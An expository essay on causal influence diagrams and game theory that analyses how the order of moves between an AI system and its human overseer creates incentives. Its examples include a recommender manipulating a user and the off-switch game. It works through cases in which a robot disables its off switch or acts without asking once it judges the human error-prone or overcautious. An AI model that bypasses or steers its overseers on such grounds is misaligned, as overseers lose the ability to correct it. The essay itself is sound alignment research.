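# Who observes whom: how the order of moves between an AI system and its human overseer changes predicted incentives

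## What an observation arrow between two decisions says

A causal game is a diagram of a situation in which two or more decision-makers act, each with its own payoffs. The nodes stand for things that can vary, and the arrows for the influences between them. AI safety researchers use these diagrams to work out what an AI system that maximises its payoff would have reason to do, including to the people who oversee it. The answers depend heavily on whether an arrow joins the AI's decision to the human's, and on which way it points.

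Suppose an AI system (A) and a human (H) each make one decision. An arrow from A to H means the human knows the AI's decision when making their own. This is the AI-first order, with the AI as leader and the human as follower. For example, a coding assistant submits a patch, and an engineer merges or rejects it. An arrow from H to A means the AI knows the human's decision when making its own, as when the engineer writes an instruction and the assistant acts on it. This is the human-first order, with the human as leader and the AI as follower. With no arrow, neither knows the other's decision when choosing. For example, the engineer decides whether to freeze the code for a release while the assistant, which can't see the release calendar, decides whether to push a change.

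An arrow that ends in a decision is an observation arrow. It means only that the decision-maker can see the value at the arrow's tail when choosing. The arrow is still correct if the engineer merges every patch without reading it, as long as the patch was there to read.

The arrow changes the range of plans open to the follower. Suppose the assistant can submit a small patch or a large one. Without an arrow, the engineer has two plans, merge or reject. With an arrow from A to H, the engineer has four: merge everything, reject everything, merge only small patches, or merge only large ones. The assistant still has two plans, but the engineer's choice can now depend on the assistant's, and the assistant may have reason to take that into account.

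These diagrams cannot have arrows in both directions between two decisions, because that would form a cycle. Their definition forbids cycles because, if each decision took the other as an input, the two plans might have no joint solution, or more than one. Suppose each side has two options. If the AI plans to match the human and the human plans to do the opposite of the AI, no pair of choices satisfies both plans. If both plan to match, two pairs do, and the diagram doesn't determine which one occurs. A back-and-forth exchange can be drawn as a series of decisions, such as the AI's draft, the human's comment and the AI's revision, with each arrow running from an earlier choice to a later one.

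The timing of a decision matters only if it changes what the agent knows when it decides. A manager who decides at five o'clock without having opened the AI's noon report is in the same position as one who decides at noon. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) make this point about their models in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, and add that it also holds for game trees, the older branching diagrams that lay out every possible sequence of moves. Their procedure for turning a causal game into a tree produces one tree for each ordering of the variables that respects the arrows. If there is no arrow between A and H, there are two trees, one with the AI at the root and one with the human there, and both have the same equilibria as the original diagram.

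### Nodes and payoffs

The version with a single decision-maker is the causal influence diagram. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a graph without cycles, with three kinds of node. Chance nodes, which the paper calls structure nodes, take their values from the world. The decision-maker sets the values of decision nodes, and utility nodes hold payoffs and have no outgoing arrows. Arrows into chance and utility nodes represent causes. In the paper's running example, a recommender system picks posts, the posts affect the user's opinions, and posts and opinions together affect clicks, which are the system's payoff. The user makes no decision in this diagram, and her opinions are a chance node.

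A causal game adds at least one more decision-maker. It is usually drawn with circles for chance, squares for decisions and diamonds for payoffs. Each player has a colour, and a player's total payoff is the sum of the diamonds in that colour. For the game to be causal, setting a variable from outside must change only what lies downstream of it, whatever plans the players adopt.

A missing arrow is as informative as one that is drawn. Hammond and colleagues use a hiring game in which the human moves first. A worker, who is either hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university, and a firm's automated hiring system then decides whether to offer a job. The diagram has an arrow from the worker's temperament to the worker's decision, and another from that decision to the hiring system's. It has no arrow from temperament to the hiring system's decision, so the system knows whether the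 worker went to university but has to guess whether the worker is hard-working. Fox (2024) points out in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning* that a game tree needs four nodes for the hiring system's choice, with markings to show which of them the system cannot tell apart. The diagram represents the same choice with one node and shows what the system cannot observe by omitting the arrow from temperament.

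### Decision rules, equilibrium and backward induction

The plans counted above are called decision rules. A decision rule gives a choice, or a probability for each option, for every combination of values the decision-maker might observe. "Merge only small patches" is an example. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of decision rules, one for each decision, such that no player can raise its expected payoff by changing its own rules while the other players keep theirs.

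When one player observes the other, backward induction is a simple way to look for an equilibrium. It solves the follower's choice first, for each move the leader might have made, and then solves the leader's choice given those responses. Hammond and colleagues give an example with two warehouse robots. Robot one fulfils orders and can move quickly or slowly, but it sometimes breaks things when it hurries. Robot two keeps the warehouse in order and can patrol or stay put. A patrol repairs breakages, but it uses energy and sometimes blocks robot one's way. Robot two sees how robot one moves. The expected payoffs are below, with robot one's first in each cell.

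| | Robot two patrols | Robot two stays put |
|---|---|---|
| Robot one moves quickly | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Robot one moves slowly | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |

If robot one moves quickly, robot two, the follower, gets 5 from patrolling and 4 from staying put. If robot one moves slowly, robot two gets 6 from staying put and 5 from patrolling. Robot two therefore patrols only after a quick move, so robot one gets 2 whichever way it moves.

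The tie depends on the exact payoffs. If robot one's payoff from a quick move under patrol drops from 2 to 1.9, robot one does strictly better by going slowly. If we keep the 1.9 but delete the arrow, quick beats slow whether or not robot two patrols (1.9 against 1 with a patrol, 4 against 2 without), so robot one hurries and robot two's best reply is to patrol. The outcome is the same if we reverse the arrow, so that robot one sees whether robot two is on patrol. The payoffs and options are identical in all three diagrams, but robot one slows down only in the first, where robot two observes robot one's move. If robot one is an AI system and robot two is a human overseer, that diagram is the AI-first order.

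Backward induction also discards some equilibria. In the original game, one equilibrium has robot one hurry and robot two patrol whatever robot one does, since moving slowly would then give robot one a payoff of only 1. But if robot one did move slowly, robot two would do better to stay put, so its plan to patrol anyway is what game theorists call a non-credible threat. An observation arrow doesn't show whether a player could bind itself in advance to carry out such a threat.

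The method works only if the follower's best choice, given what the follower sees, is settled before anyone fixes the leader's rule. The hiring game doesn't meet this condition, because whether a graduate is worth hiring depends on which workers go to university. For example, suppose half of all workers are hard-working. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and getting a degree reduces a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one and loses 1 when it turns a hard worker away. In one equilibrium, nobody goes to university, the system hires people without degrees, and the worker's expected payoff is 5. In another, everybody goes, the system hires graduates and would hire non-graduates at most three times in five, and the worker's expected payoff is 3.5. In a third, both sides randomise to some extent, and the worker's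 expected payoff is 4. All three equilibria come from the same graph and the same numbers, and finding them requires solving for the worker's and the system's rules together.

### Where the formalism comes from

Howard, Matheson and others developed influence diagrams within decision analysis in the 1970s and 1980s to help one person or organisation choose well. Koller and Milch extended them to several players in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (2003; first version 2001), mostly to represent and solve games efficiently. A game tree can grow exponentially with the number of variables, whereas a diagram shows which variables affect which, so a large game can often be split into smaller ones. In *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that trees remain better for some problems where play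 stops early on one branch and continues on another.

The arrows between chance nodes in Koller and Milch's diagrams need not stand for causes. Work by Heckerman and Shachter in the 1990s and Dawid in 2002 had given single-player diagrams a causal reading. Decision analysts had used the diagrams to advise a decision-maker, but Everitt and colleagues later used them to predict what a machine-learning system will do when its training optimises a given objective. The 2023 paper by Hammond and colleagues combined the causal reading with multi-player diagrams. It also defines structural causal games, in which each variable follows a deterministic function of its parents and an independent noise term. These games let an analyst ask what the human would have done had the AI acted differently on the same occasion.

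### Four kinds of incentive

Most of the argument over the direction of the arrow uses four concepts from the single-player theory. In the fourth post of their series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain these concepts with the example of Mr Jones, who decides in the morning whether to water his lawn. By then he has seen the weather forecast and whether the newspaper came.

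An observation is requisite if the diagram allows it to provide information about the decision-maker's payoff beyond what their other observations provide. For example, Mr Jones's forecast is requisite, but the arrival of his newspaper is not.

A variable has value of information if seeing it before choosing would raise the decision-maker's best achievable expected payoff. For example, Mr Jones would water better if he knew the actual weather, which he currently doesn't observe. The concept applies only to variables that the decision does not influence, because an arrow from a consequence back into the decision would create a cycle. In the AI-first order, value of information therefore does not apply to the human's verdict on the AI's action.

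A variable has a response incentive if every optimal decision rule makes the choice depend on it, so that changing the variable by hand would change the choice in at least some circumstances. Mr Jones has a response incentive on the forecast and also on the weather, which affects his choice through the forecast. This is the concept that matters for instructions, because people who want an AI system to switch off when told to want it to respond to the command. But a system that reads the command in order to evade it is also responding. The same post concedes that the graph can distinguish a response from no response, but not yet an appropriate response from a bad one.

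A variable has an instrumental control incentive if the decision can affect it and the payoff can change as a result. Mr Jones has one on the greenness of his grass but none on the weather, which he would like to control but cannot. The formal test splits the decision into two copies, one that acts only through the variable in question and one that acts through every other channel. The incentive exists if the first copy affects the payoff. For the recommender, the analyst compares the clicks a default post gets with the clicks it would get if the user held the opinions that some other post would have given her. If the two numbers differ, the system has an instrumental control incentive on her opinions.

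An analyst can often rule out one of these incentives from the shape of the graph alone, without any numbers. The graph can never establish that the incentive exists, only that some payoffs and probabilities consistent with the graph would produce it. All four definitions, however, assume a single decision in a setting where nobody else adapts. Some familiar facts fail when there is a second player. More information can never hurt a lone decision-maker, who can ignore it, but it can hurt a player whose opponents know about it. For example, a card player will win less from rivals who know that he has seen their hands.

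### Choosing the arrow

Which arrow to draw between two decisions is a claim about the world, and an analyst can get it wrong. The correct arrow depends on what each party can know when choosing, not on who has the higher rank or owns the system. An experiment can test this by changing one decision and checking whether the other responds. If an editor reads an AI's finished article before deciding whether to print it, the arrow runs from the AI's decision to the editor's. A different article may change the editor's verdict, but a different verdict leaves the finished article as it was. If a user ticks "less politics" before an app has shown her anything, the arrow runs from her decision to the AI's. Changing the setting changes the feed, but changing the feed cannot alter the setting she already chose. If she changes the setting the next day after scrolling, that is a new decision, which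 needs its own node and an arrow into it from the posts she saw.

An overseer often sees only a summary, a log or a sample of what an AI system did. The diagram then needs a chance node for what the overseer sees, with an arrow into it from the AI's action and an arrow from it to the human's decision, and no direct arrow between the two decisions. If the AI also writes the summary, that is another decision for the AI. In *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*, Antos and Pfeffer list the ability to reveal information to another player or withhold it among the basic reasons a player can have for caring about a choice, and call it revealing-denying. Drawing a direct arrow from the AI's action to the human's decision assumes that the AI has no such choice.

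## The view that the direction of the arrow fixes the incentives

If a human sees what an AI system did before deciding, the AI may have a reason to choose its action for its effect on the human's decision. If the AI instead reacts to the human's decision, it cannot have that reason, whatever the payoffs, because its action cannot affect that decision. The best support for this view is a pair of theorems that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2021. Each is a test of which paths a diagram contains. Neither refers to turn order, but reversing the arrow between two decisions changes the paths.

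The approach is appealing because it requires little information. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, an earlier version of part of the same work, point out that we can expect a chess program to go after its opponent's queen without knowing how the program works, if we assume only that it is "smart enough" to do what serves its goal. We do have to know the arrows, but an AI system's designers often know them already, since many follow from their choices about what the system sees and what it gets rewarded for.

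### Two tests on a diagram

The control test covers instrumental control incentives. A diagram allows such an incentive on a variable X if and only if a directed path, meaning a route that follows the arrows forwards, runs from the decision through X to the decision-maker's payoff. The "only if" half is easy to prove. If no directed path leads from the decision to X, the decision cannot change X. If none leads from X to the payoff, changing X does not change the payoff. In both cases, the decision cannot affect the payoff through X, for any choice of payoffs and probabilities. For the "if" half, Everitt and colleagues show how to choose payoffs and probabilities that produce the incentive in any diagram with such a path.

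The requirement that the path start at the decision corrects an earlier definition from the same researchers, which counted every variable that an agent would gain from setting directly. Carey and colleagues note that under the earlier definition, a chess program has an incentive to bring about its opponent's immediate resignation, even when none of its moves could do so. Everitt and colleagues kept the older idea under the name "value of control". The distinction between the two definitions separates the two orders of play.

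The test for a response incentive on X has two steps. The first deletes every observation arrow that is not requisite, and the second checks whether a directed path from X to the decision remains. A response incentive on X is possible if and only if such a path remains.

An analyst can tell from the graph whether an observation is requisite by applying the rules of d-separation, treating the decision and the other observations as known. Information can travel along arrows in either direction, but it stops at a known variable in the middle of a chain. Once you know that the lawn is wet, for example, learning that the sprinkler ran doesn't help you predict whether your shoes will get wet. Information also stops at a known common cause. Where two arrows point into the same variable, knowing that variable lets information pass instead of stopping it. Rain and the sprinkler may be unrelated, but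 if you know that the lawn is wet and then learn that the sprinkler was off, you should think rain more likely.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the response test with a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their diagram, race affects which school a student attends, school affects education, and education affects grades, while gender affects none of these. The test therefore removes the arrow from gender to the prediction because it is not requisite, but keeps the arrow from school. Because race affects school, the diagram allows a response incentive on race, even though race is not an input to the model. If the university stops giving the model applicants' high schools, that incentive disappears.

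Likewise, an AI that responds to a human's instruction also responds, indirectly, to whatever led the human to give it.

### Posts, opinions and clicks

The full diagram of the 2021 recommender adds two nodes to the posts, opinions and clicks, one for the user's original opinions and one for the system's model of them, which the system uses to choose posts. The user's original opinions and the posts together produce what the paper calls her influenced opinions.

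Only the clicks and the influenced opinions lie on a directed path from the posts to the payoff, so the control test allows an instrumental control incentive on the influenced opinions. For example, Everitt and colleagues suggest that if emotional users click more predictably, a recommender may get more clicks by introducing posts that stir strong emotions. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, so they have value of control, meaning the system would gain from being able to set them. They have no instrumental control incentive because no post can change the opinions the user arrived with.

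The response test is also positive. The system's model of the user's opinions helps it predict what she will click on, so the arrow from the model to the posts stays, and a directed path runs from her original opinions through the model to the posts. The system may therefore adapt to the user's original opinions while trying to change her later ones. The control incentive on opinions goes away if the designers reward predicted clicks instead of real ones, provided that the predictions ignore any change in the user.

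Everitt and colleagues remark that the worry about advanced AI systems manipulating their human overseers is also a worry about an instrumental control incentive, in this case on the overseer's behaviour. But the user in their diagram makes no decision, so we have to give the human a decision before we can ask about the order of moves.

### The tests in both orders

The simplest diagram of this kind has one decision for the AI, one for the human, and a payoff for each. Both decisions affect both payoffs, and only the arrow between the decisions varies.

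In the AI-first order, a directed path runs from the AI's action to the human's decision and on to the AI's payoff. Under the control test, the AI can therefore have an instrumental control incentive on the human's decision. The coding assistant, for example, may write its patch to make the engineer more likely to merge it. The AI has no response incentive on the human's decision, because it acts before the human decides.

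This incentive matters only if the human has a reason to react to the AI's action, which means the action must be requisite for the human's decision. Suppose a clerk approves or rejects documents that an AI drafts, and earns a fixed fee for each approval whatever the document contains. The clerk sees every draft, so there is an arrow from the AI's action to the clerk's decision. But the clerk's payoff depends only on the clerk's own choice, so the draft adds no information about it. A clerk who maximises that payoff approves everything, and the AI gains nothing by tailoring its drafts to the clerk.

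In the human-first order, no directed path leads from the AI's action to the human's decision, so the AI cannot have an instrumental control incentive on that decision. The human's decision affects the AI's payoff, so it is requisite for the AI, and the diagram allows a response incentive. The human now has a path like the one the AI had when it moved first, running from the human's decision through the AI's action to the human's payoff. For example, an engineer may word an instruction in a certain way because of what the assistant will do with it.

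The AI may still be worse off under the instruction it got, and would have chosen a different one if it could. In the terms of the 2021 paper, the human's decision can have value of control for the AI in this order, much like the resignation in chess. But the AI can't influence that decision, at least through this action. If the AI also acted yesterday, and the human saw the result before giving today's instruction, yesterday's action is a separate decision with its own path to the human's decision.

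The strongest case for this view is that having the human move first removes the AI's reason to steer the human's choice, whatever the payoffs, including those the designers failed to anticipate.

### Whose rule one has to know

Koller and Milch's work on multi-player diagrams, which predates these incentive tests, contains a related idea called strategic relevance. As *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) restates it, one decision relies on another if changing only the other's decision rule can make an optimal rule for the first suboptimal. Roughly, you rely on someone if you have to know their rule to choose your own.

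This too has a graph test, which Hammond and colleagues reproduce. The test attaches an extra node to the other player's decision to represent their rule, then checks whether that node carries information about your downstream payoffs, given your own decision and what you observe. In the AI-first order, the human observes the AI's action, which lies on the chain between the AI's rule and the human's payoff. The human therefore doesn't need to know the rule. For example, an engineer who can read a patch can judge it without knowing how the assistant tends to write patches. The AI does need to know how the human will respond, so backward induction can solve for the human's rule first and then the AI's.

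The table lists what the diagram permits for each order, when both decisions affect both payoffs and neither side has private information.

| | AI-first | No arrow | Human-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI may act to influence the human's decision | yes | no | no |
| The AI's action may depend on the human's decision | no | no | yes |
| The AI may need to know the human's decision rule | yes | yes | no |
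| The human may need to know the AI's decision rule | no | yes | yes |

The middle column shows the difference between relevance and influence. When neither side observes the other, the AI may need to predict the human's action to choose well, but its own action can't change what the human does.

The pattern fails when one player has private information. In the hiring game, the firm's system sees the worker's decision but still needs to know the worker's rule. Two arrows meet at that decision, one from the rule and one from the worker's temperament, so what the system can infer about temperament from the decision depends on the rule. Likewise, if an AI knows something that its overseer doesn't, the overseer has to know both what the AI did and what it would have done had it known something else.

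Pfeffer and Gal (2007), in *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, ask when a player in one of these diagrams has any reason to care about its own decision, and find four patterns that cover all the cases. The simplest is direct effect, where the decision influences the player's payoff without passing through anyone else's decision. Another is manipulation, where a player gets someone else to act differently by changing what is in that person's interest. *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*, which turns the patterns into a search algorithm, looks for three paths in the case of manipulation:

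- from the first player's decision to the second player's decision, with no other decision in between;
- from the second player's decision to the first player's payoff;
- from the first player's decision to the second player's payoff, by a route that avoids the second player's decision.

In the AI-first diagram, all three paths exist with the AI as first player. In the human-first diagram, they exist only with the human as first player, and the AI has only direct effect. So this older, fully multi-player analysis agrees with the control test about who can influence whom. It also explains why the AI can't influence the clerk this way, since the clerk's payoff doesn't depend on the draft and the third path is therefore missing. A player can also influence another by signalling, as the worker does by getting a degree. The action then matters to the other player because of what it reveals.

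"Manipulation" is a technical term here and need not be sinister. A shop that cuts its prices so that more people come in meets all three conditions. The control test is also neutral, since a recommender may have an instrumental control incentive on whether the user keeps reading and act on it by finding her better articles.

### A plain post or a sensational one

A small numerical game shows how much of this view holds. Its payoffs are illustrative and don't come from any published study. A recommender shows a user either a plain post or a sensational one. The user browses either broadly, across many topics, or narrowly, staying with more of the same. The recommender's payoff comes first in each cell.

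| | User browses broadly | User browses narrowly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain post | 1, 3 | 4, 2 |
| Sensational post | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

The recommender's payoff is 3 for narrow browsing plus 1 for a plain post, so a plain post is better for it by 1 whatever the user does. The user prefers to browse broadly after a plain post (3 against 2) and narrowly after a sensational one (1 against 0).

In the AI-first order, the user sees the post before choosing how to browse. A plain post leads her to browse broadly, which gives the recommender a payoff of 1. A sensational post leads her to browse narrowly, which gives it 3. The recommender therefore chooses the sensational post, and the payoffs are (3, 1).

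In the human-first order, the user picks a browsing mode and the recommender sees it before choosing the post. The plain post is better for the recommender whichever mode she picks, so it chooses that one. The user then gets 3 from browsing broadly and 2 from browsing narrowly, so she browses broadly and the outcome is (1, 3). The outcome is the same, for the same reasons, if neither sees the other's choice.

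The recommender benefits from the sensational post only through its effect on the user. Switching from plain to sensational directly lowers the recommender's payoff by 1, but the resulting change in her browsing raises it by 3. The recommender's incentive to influence her browsing also meets the formal definition of an instrumental control incentive. If the sensational post stayed on the screen but the user browsed as she would have after a plain one, the recommender's payoff would fall from 3 to 0. Because these two payoffs differ, the incentive is present in this game and not merely possible.

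The diagram for the human-first version allows two incentives, but neither arises with these numbers. The user's browsing affects the recommender's payoff, so it is a requisite observation, and the response test allows a response incentive. However, the recommender shows the plain post whatever the user does, so it doesn't respond to her browsing, and she has no actual instrumental control incentive on the post.

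If the recommender gets 5 instead of 3 for showing a sensational post when the user browses narrowly, its best rule now depends on what she does. It prefers the sensational post after narrow browsing (5 against 4) and still prefers the plain one after broad browsing (1 against 0). In the human-first order, she still browses broadly and the outcome is still (1, 3), but part of her reason is now that narrow browsing would bring her sensational posts and a payoff of 1. Both incentives are now present, although the graph and the outcome have not changed.

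This change also affects the game with no arrow. Plain and broad is still an equilibrium, but so is sensational and narrow, with payoffs of (5, 1), and in a third equilibrium both players randomise evenly. In the second, the recommender posts sensational material because it expects the user to browse narrowly whatever it posts. The control test correctly shows that the recommender has no reason to influence her, but she may still see sensational posts.

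An incentive can also exist without changing behaviour. If narrow browsing is worth only 0.5 to the recommender and the other original payoffs stay the same, then in the AI-first order it gets 0.5 from the sensational post and 1 from the plain one, so it chooses the plain post. It still has an instrumental control incentive on her browsing, because it would gain if she browsed narrowly, but the sensational post would directly lose it more than that gain. With these payoffs, the recommender chooses the sensational post only when narrow browsing is worth more than 1 to it. No test on the graph can find that threshold. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that their approach does not help to compare the strength of different incentives.

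The outcomes above for games with an arrow all come from backward induction, but each order of the original game has another equilibrium that rests on a non-credible threat. In the AI-first order, the user could plan to browse broadly whatever she sees, which would make the plain post the recommender's best choice. In the human-first order, the recommender could plan to answer broad browsing with a sensational post, which would push the user into narrow browsing and give (4, 2). If the recommender could bind itself to this plan, it would influence the user even while moving second. The control test doesn't detect this influence because it covers the effects of actions, not of rules that others know in advance.

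### One decision at a time

Both theorems, like the definitions behind them, cover a single decision, so an analyst applying them to a diagram with two decisions must first deal with the other one. The same researchers discuss two options in the fourth post of their series. One is to assume that everybody else follows a fixed rule, which turns the other player's decision into a chance node. In the calculation with the sensational post, the user followed a fixed rule of browsing broadly after a plain post and narrowly after a sensational one. The other option is to merge all the decisions into one choice of an overall plan. This works only when the same agent makes all the decisions, so it does not apply to an AI and a human.

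Holding rules fixed is a problem because other people may adapt to the change we imagine when applying an incentive definition, as the card player's rivals do once they know he has seen their hands. Everitt and colleagues say the single-decision test can be used when no other rule would adapt to the change.

Their example of what can otherwise go wrong comes from reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In an actor-critic system, one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) scores them. The actor's payoff is the score, and the critic's payoff depends on how well its scores predict the actual reward. Actions change the state of the environment, which affects the reward. No directed path runs from the state to the actor's payoff, so by the control test the actor has no instrumental control incentive on the state. In practice it behaves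 as if it had one, because the critic's scores adapt until they follow the reward, and the actor then does best by steering towards high-reward states.

This case damages the view more than the sensational post does, because the behaviour appears even though the test rules it out. In the post example, the tests allowed an incentive that didn't arise with the numbers used, which is to be expected from a test of possibility. The human-first guarantee has the same problem if the human adapts their instructions to how the AI has been carrying them out. A user who learns that an assistant does sloppy work on long tasks may start giving it short ones, although no single piece of work influenced the instruction that prompted it.

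Researchers still apply the single-decision test, one action at a time. *MONA* (2025), for example, proposes a way of training AI agents that discourages multi-step plans to game their rewards. A MONA agent optimises each action for its immediate reward and an approval score, not for the rewards of later steps. The paper's proof applies the control test to one action. It shows that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent can have a control incentive on every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent can have one only on the next state, the immediate reward and the approval score. The approval score is included because it is downstream of the action. If a human gives the approval, the agent still moves first and may have reason to influence the human's verdict.

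The proved results for more than one decision cover other questions. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024) describes a complete graph test, developed by van Merwijk and colleagues in 2022, that determines which observations can be useful to a single agent who makes several decisions. The test requires the agent to remember, at each decision, everything relevant that it knew or did earlier. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) notes that Milch and Koller extended the test for requisite observations to several players in 2008. In 2023, Everitt and colleagues still listed incentive tests for several decisions and several agents as future work, and no such test for instrumental control or response incentives seems to have appeared since.

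Pfeffer and Gal's four patterns may be the nearest thing to a graphical test of incentives that lets every player choose its own rule, so the human doesn't have to be turned into a chance node. Their results apply when every player ignores distinctions that make no difference to its payoff. Under that condition, a player who cares about its decision must have at least one of the patterns, and wherever a pattern exists, some payoffs and probabilities make the player care. But an AI's action nearly always has a direct effect on its own payoff, in both orders of moves, so knowing that the AI cares about its action doesn't settle whether it cares because of the human.

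## The view that the AI should propose first and the human decide last

Some researchers want the AI to propose an action and the human to approve or stop it, even though an AI that moves first may have reason to influence the human who moves after it. They argue that a suitably designed AI would choose this arrangement itself. Their main support is *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which presents a model with one robot, one human and an off switch. The model addresses the worry that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

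### Three moves and a payoff table

The robot is considering an action, such as booking a hotel for its owner. The action is worth some amount U to the human, which may be positive or negative. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it, because the designers couldn't write down what the human wants. They built the robot to maximise the human's payoff, so both players receive the same payoff.

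The robot moves first. It can act directly and bypass the human, for example by disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

| | Human switches the robot off | Human allows the action |
|---|---|---|
| Robot proposes and waits | 0 | U |
| Robot acts directly | U | U |
| Robot switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

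The human's choice matters only in the first row. The diagram shows the AI-first order, since an arrow runs from the robot's move to the human's decision. An arrow also runs from U to the human's decision, but none runs from U to the robot's decision.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the action is worth +5 with probability 0.6 and -5 with probability 0.4. Acting directly yields 0.6 × 5 - 0.4 × 5 = 1 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the robot waits, the human allows the action when it is worth +5 and stops it when it is worth -5, so waiting yields 0.6 × 5 = 3 on average, the highest of the three options.

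Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the incentive to defer, Δ, as the value of waiting minus the value of the better of the other two options. Here it is 3 - 1 = 2. In their first theorem, they prove that Δ is never negative, whatever the robot's distribution over U, if the human is rational, meaning that the human allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. If the robot also assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U, Δ is positive and waiting is the only best move.

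The proof compares waiting with acting and with switching off. Waiting avoids the bad outcomes of acting, which is worth 0.4 × 5 = 2 in the example. It also keeps the good outcomes that switching off would lose, which is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3. Δ is the smaller of these two amounts, and neither can be negative.

### Why the robot waits

The theorem holds even when the robot has little doubt. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, retells an example from Stuart Russell in which Rob, an AI assistant, may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to lie anywhere between -40 and 60. Booking outright is worth 10 on average. Asking is worth 18, because Alice says yes 60% of the time and the booking is then worth 30 on average. If the range is -10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure that she wants the hotel, and asking is still worth slightly more than booking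 outright, 40.5 compared with 40.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem on the value of information, which underlies the rule that more information can't hurt a rational decision-maker acting alone. The robot learns from the human's verdict whether U is positive, so it gains from letting the human decide.

This result is consistent with the control test, which allows an AI that moves first to have an instrumental control incentive on the human's decision. The robot in the off-switch game has that incentive, because it gains 2 by waiting and letting the human's decision affect what happens. The incentive is harmless because the human gains the same 2. If the robot instead earned 1 whenever the action went ahead, whatever U was, the order of moves would be the same, but the robot would get 1 from acting and only 0.6 from waiting, so it would bypass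 the human.

Shared payoffs don't remove every worry about influence. Neth notes that Good's theorem assumes learning leaves the options and payoffs unchanged, and that a proposal might change what Alice wants. Rob could then have a reason to make her preferences easier to satisfy.

Deference also depends on the human's decision being related to U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider treating the human as an ordinary part of the environment, a chance event with fixed probabilities unrelated to U. If acting yields 1 and this event allows the action nine times in ten, waiting yields only 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In general, waiting yields a weighted average of what acting yields and 0, so it can never beat the better of the two, and the robot has no reason to protect an off switch that is pressed at random.

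The result fails here because the human's decision no longer depends on U. If the chance node that replaces the human has an arrow from U and allows the action whenever U is positive, waiting again yields 3. An analyst can therefore hold the human's decision rule fixed, as the single-decision incentive tests require, and still predict deference, provided the rule depends on the action's value.

### A human who makes mistakes

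Humans sometimes stop good actions and allow bad ones. Suppose the human in the illustration errs with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting then yields 0.6 × 5 × (1 - e) - 0.4 × 5 × e, which simplifies to 3 - 5e. Acting still yields 1, so the robot defers only while e is at most 0.4. Above that, it acts without asking because it expects this to be better for the human.

The threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident. In the table, the payoffs stay at +5 and -5 while the probability that the action is good varies.

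| Probability that the action is good | Acting directly | Waiting for a faultless human | Highest error rate at which the robot waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 3 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 4 | 4.5 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 4.9 | 4.95 | 1% |

With equal stakes on both sides, the robot waits only if the human is no more likely to be wrong than the robot's own best guess. Unequal stakes change this threshold. In Neth's second hotel example, Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel, but he stops asking once the chance of a misleading answer passes about 1.2%. That is far below the 10% in the table, because Alice would gain 45 on average from a hotel she wants and lose only 5 from one she doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that is certain of U finds waiting optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

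They also analyse a "noisily rational" human, who errs mostly when little is at stake, and a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². In that case

Δ = σ² × E[π′] - |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, and π′ is how fast that probability rises as U rises. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the robot's uncertainty multiplied by how well the human's choices track U. The second is the loss from overruling if it happened at random. Waiting is better when the first term is larger. The paper's example of a case where waiting is worse is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of when it should stop.

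*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) avoids the convenient assumptions of bell curves and noisy rationality. It models a fallible human as a rational player whose payoffs are sometimes reversed, so that she then plays against the robot. The robot's best move depends on five numbers: the probability that U is at least 0, the average U when it is and when it isn't, and the probability that the human chooses correctly in each case.

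The two kinds of error have different effects. In the illustration, if the human allows every good action but misses half the bad ones, waiting is worth 3 - 1 = 2, so the robot still waits. If she approves everything, waiting is worth 1 and the robot is indifferent between asking and acting. But if she catches every bad action and also blocks good ones more than two-thirds of the time, waiting is worth less than 1 and the robot stops asking. So when the robot's best guess is to act, an overcautious overseer can make it bypass her, but a careless one can't, even though she provides little protection.

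One reply to this objection is that a robot should sometimes overrule a human, as the toddler case suggests. That seems right as long as the robot's estimates are good. Designers can also increase the robot's uncertainty to make it defer more, but in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduces that value. The loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from.

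### A robot with the wrong prior

The robot's threshold for deferring depends on its prior, the probability distribution over human values that it starts with. Suppose the action is good 60% of the time, but the robot's prior puts the figure at 99%, and the human errs 5% of the time. The robot tolerates an error rate of only 1%, so it acts, which yields 1 on average. Waiting would have yielded 3 - 0.25 = 2.75. The robot's overconfidence makes it underestimate both the risk of acting and the value of letting the human stop it.

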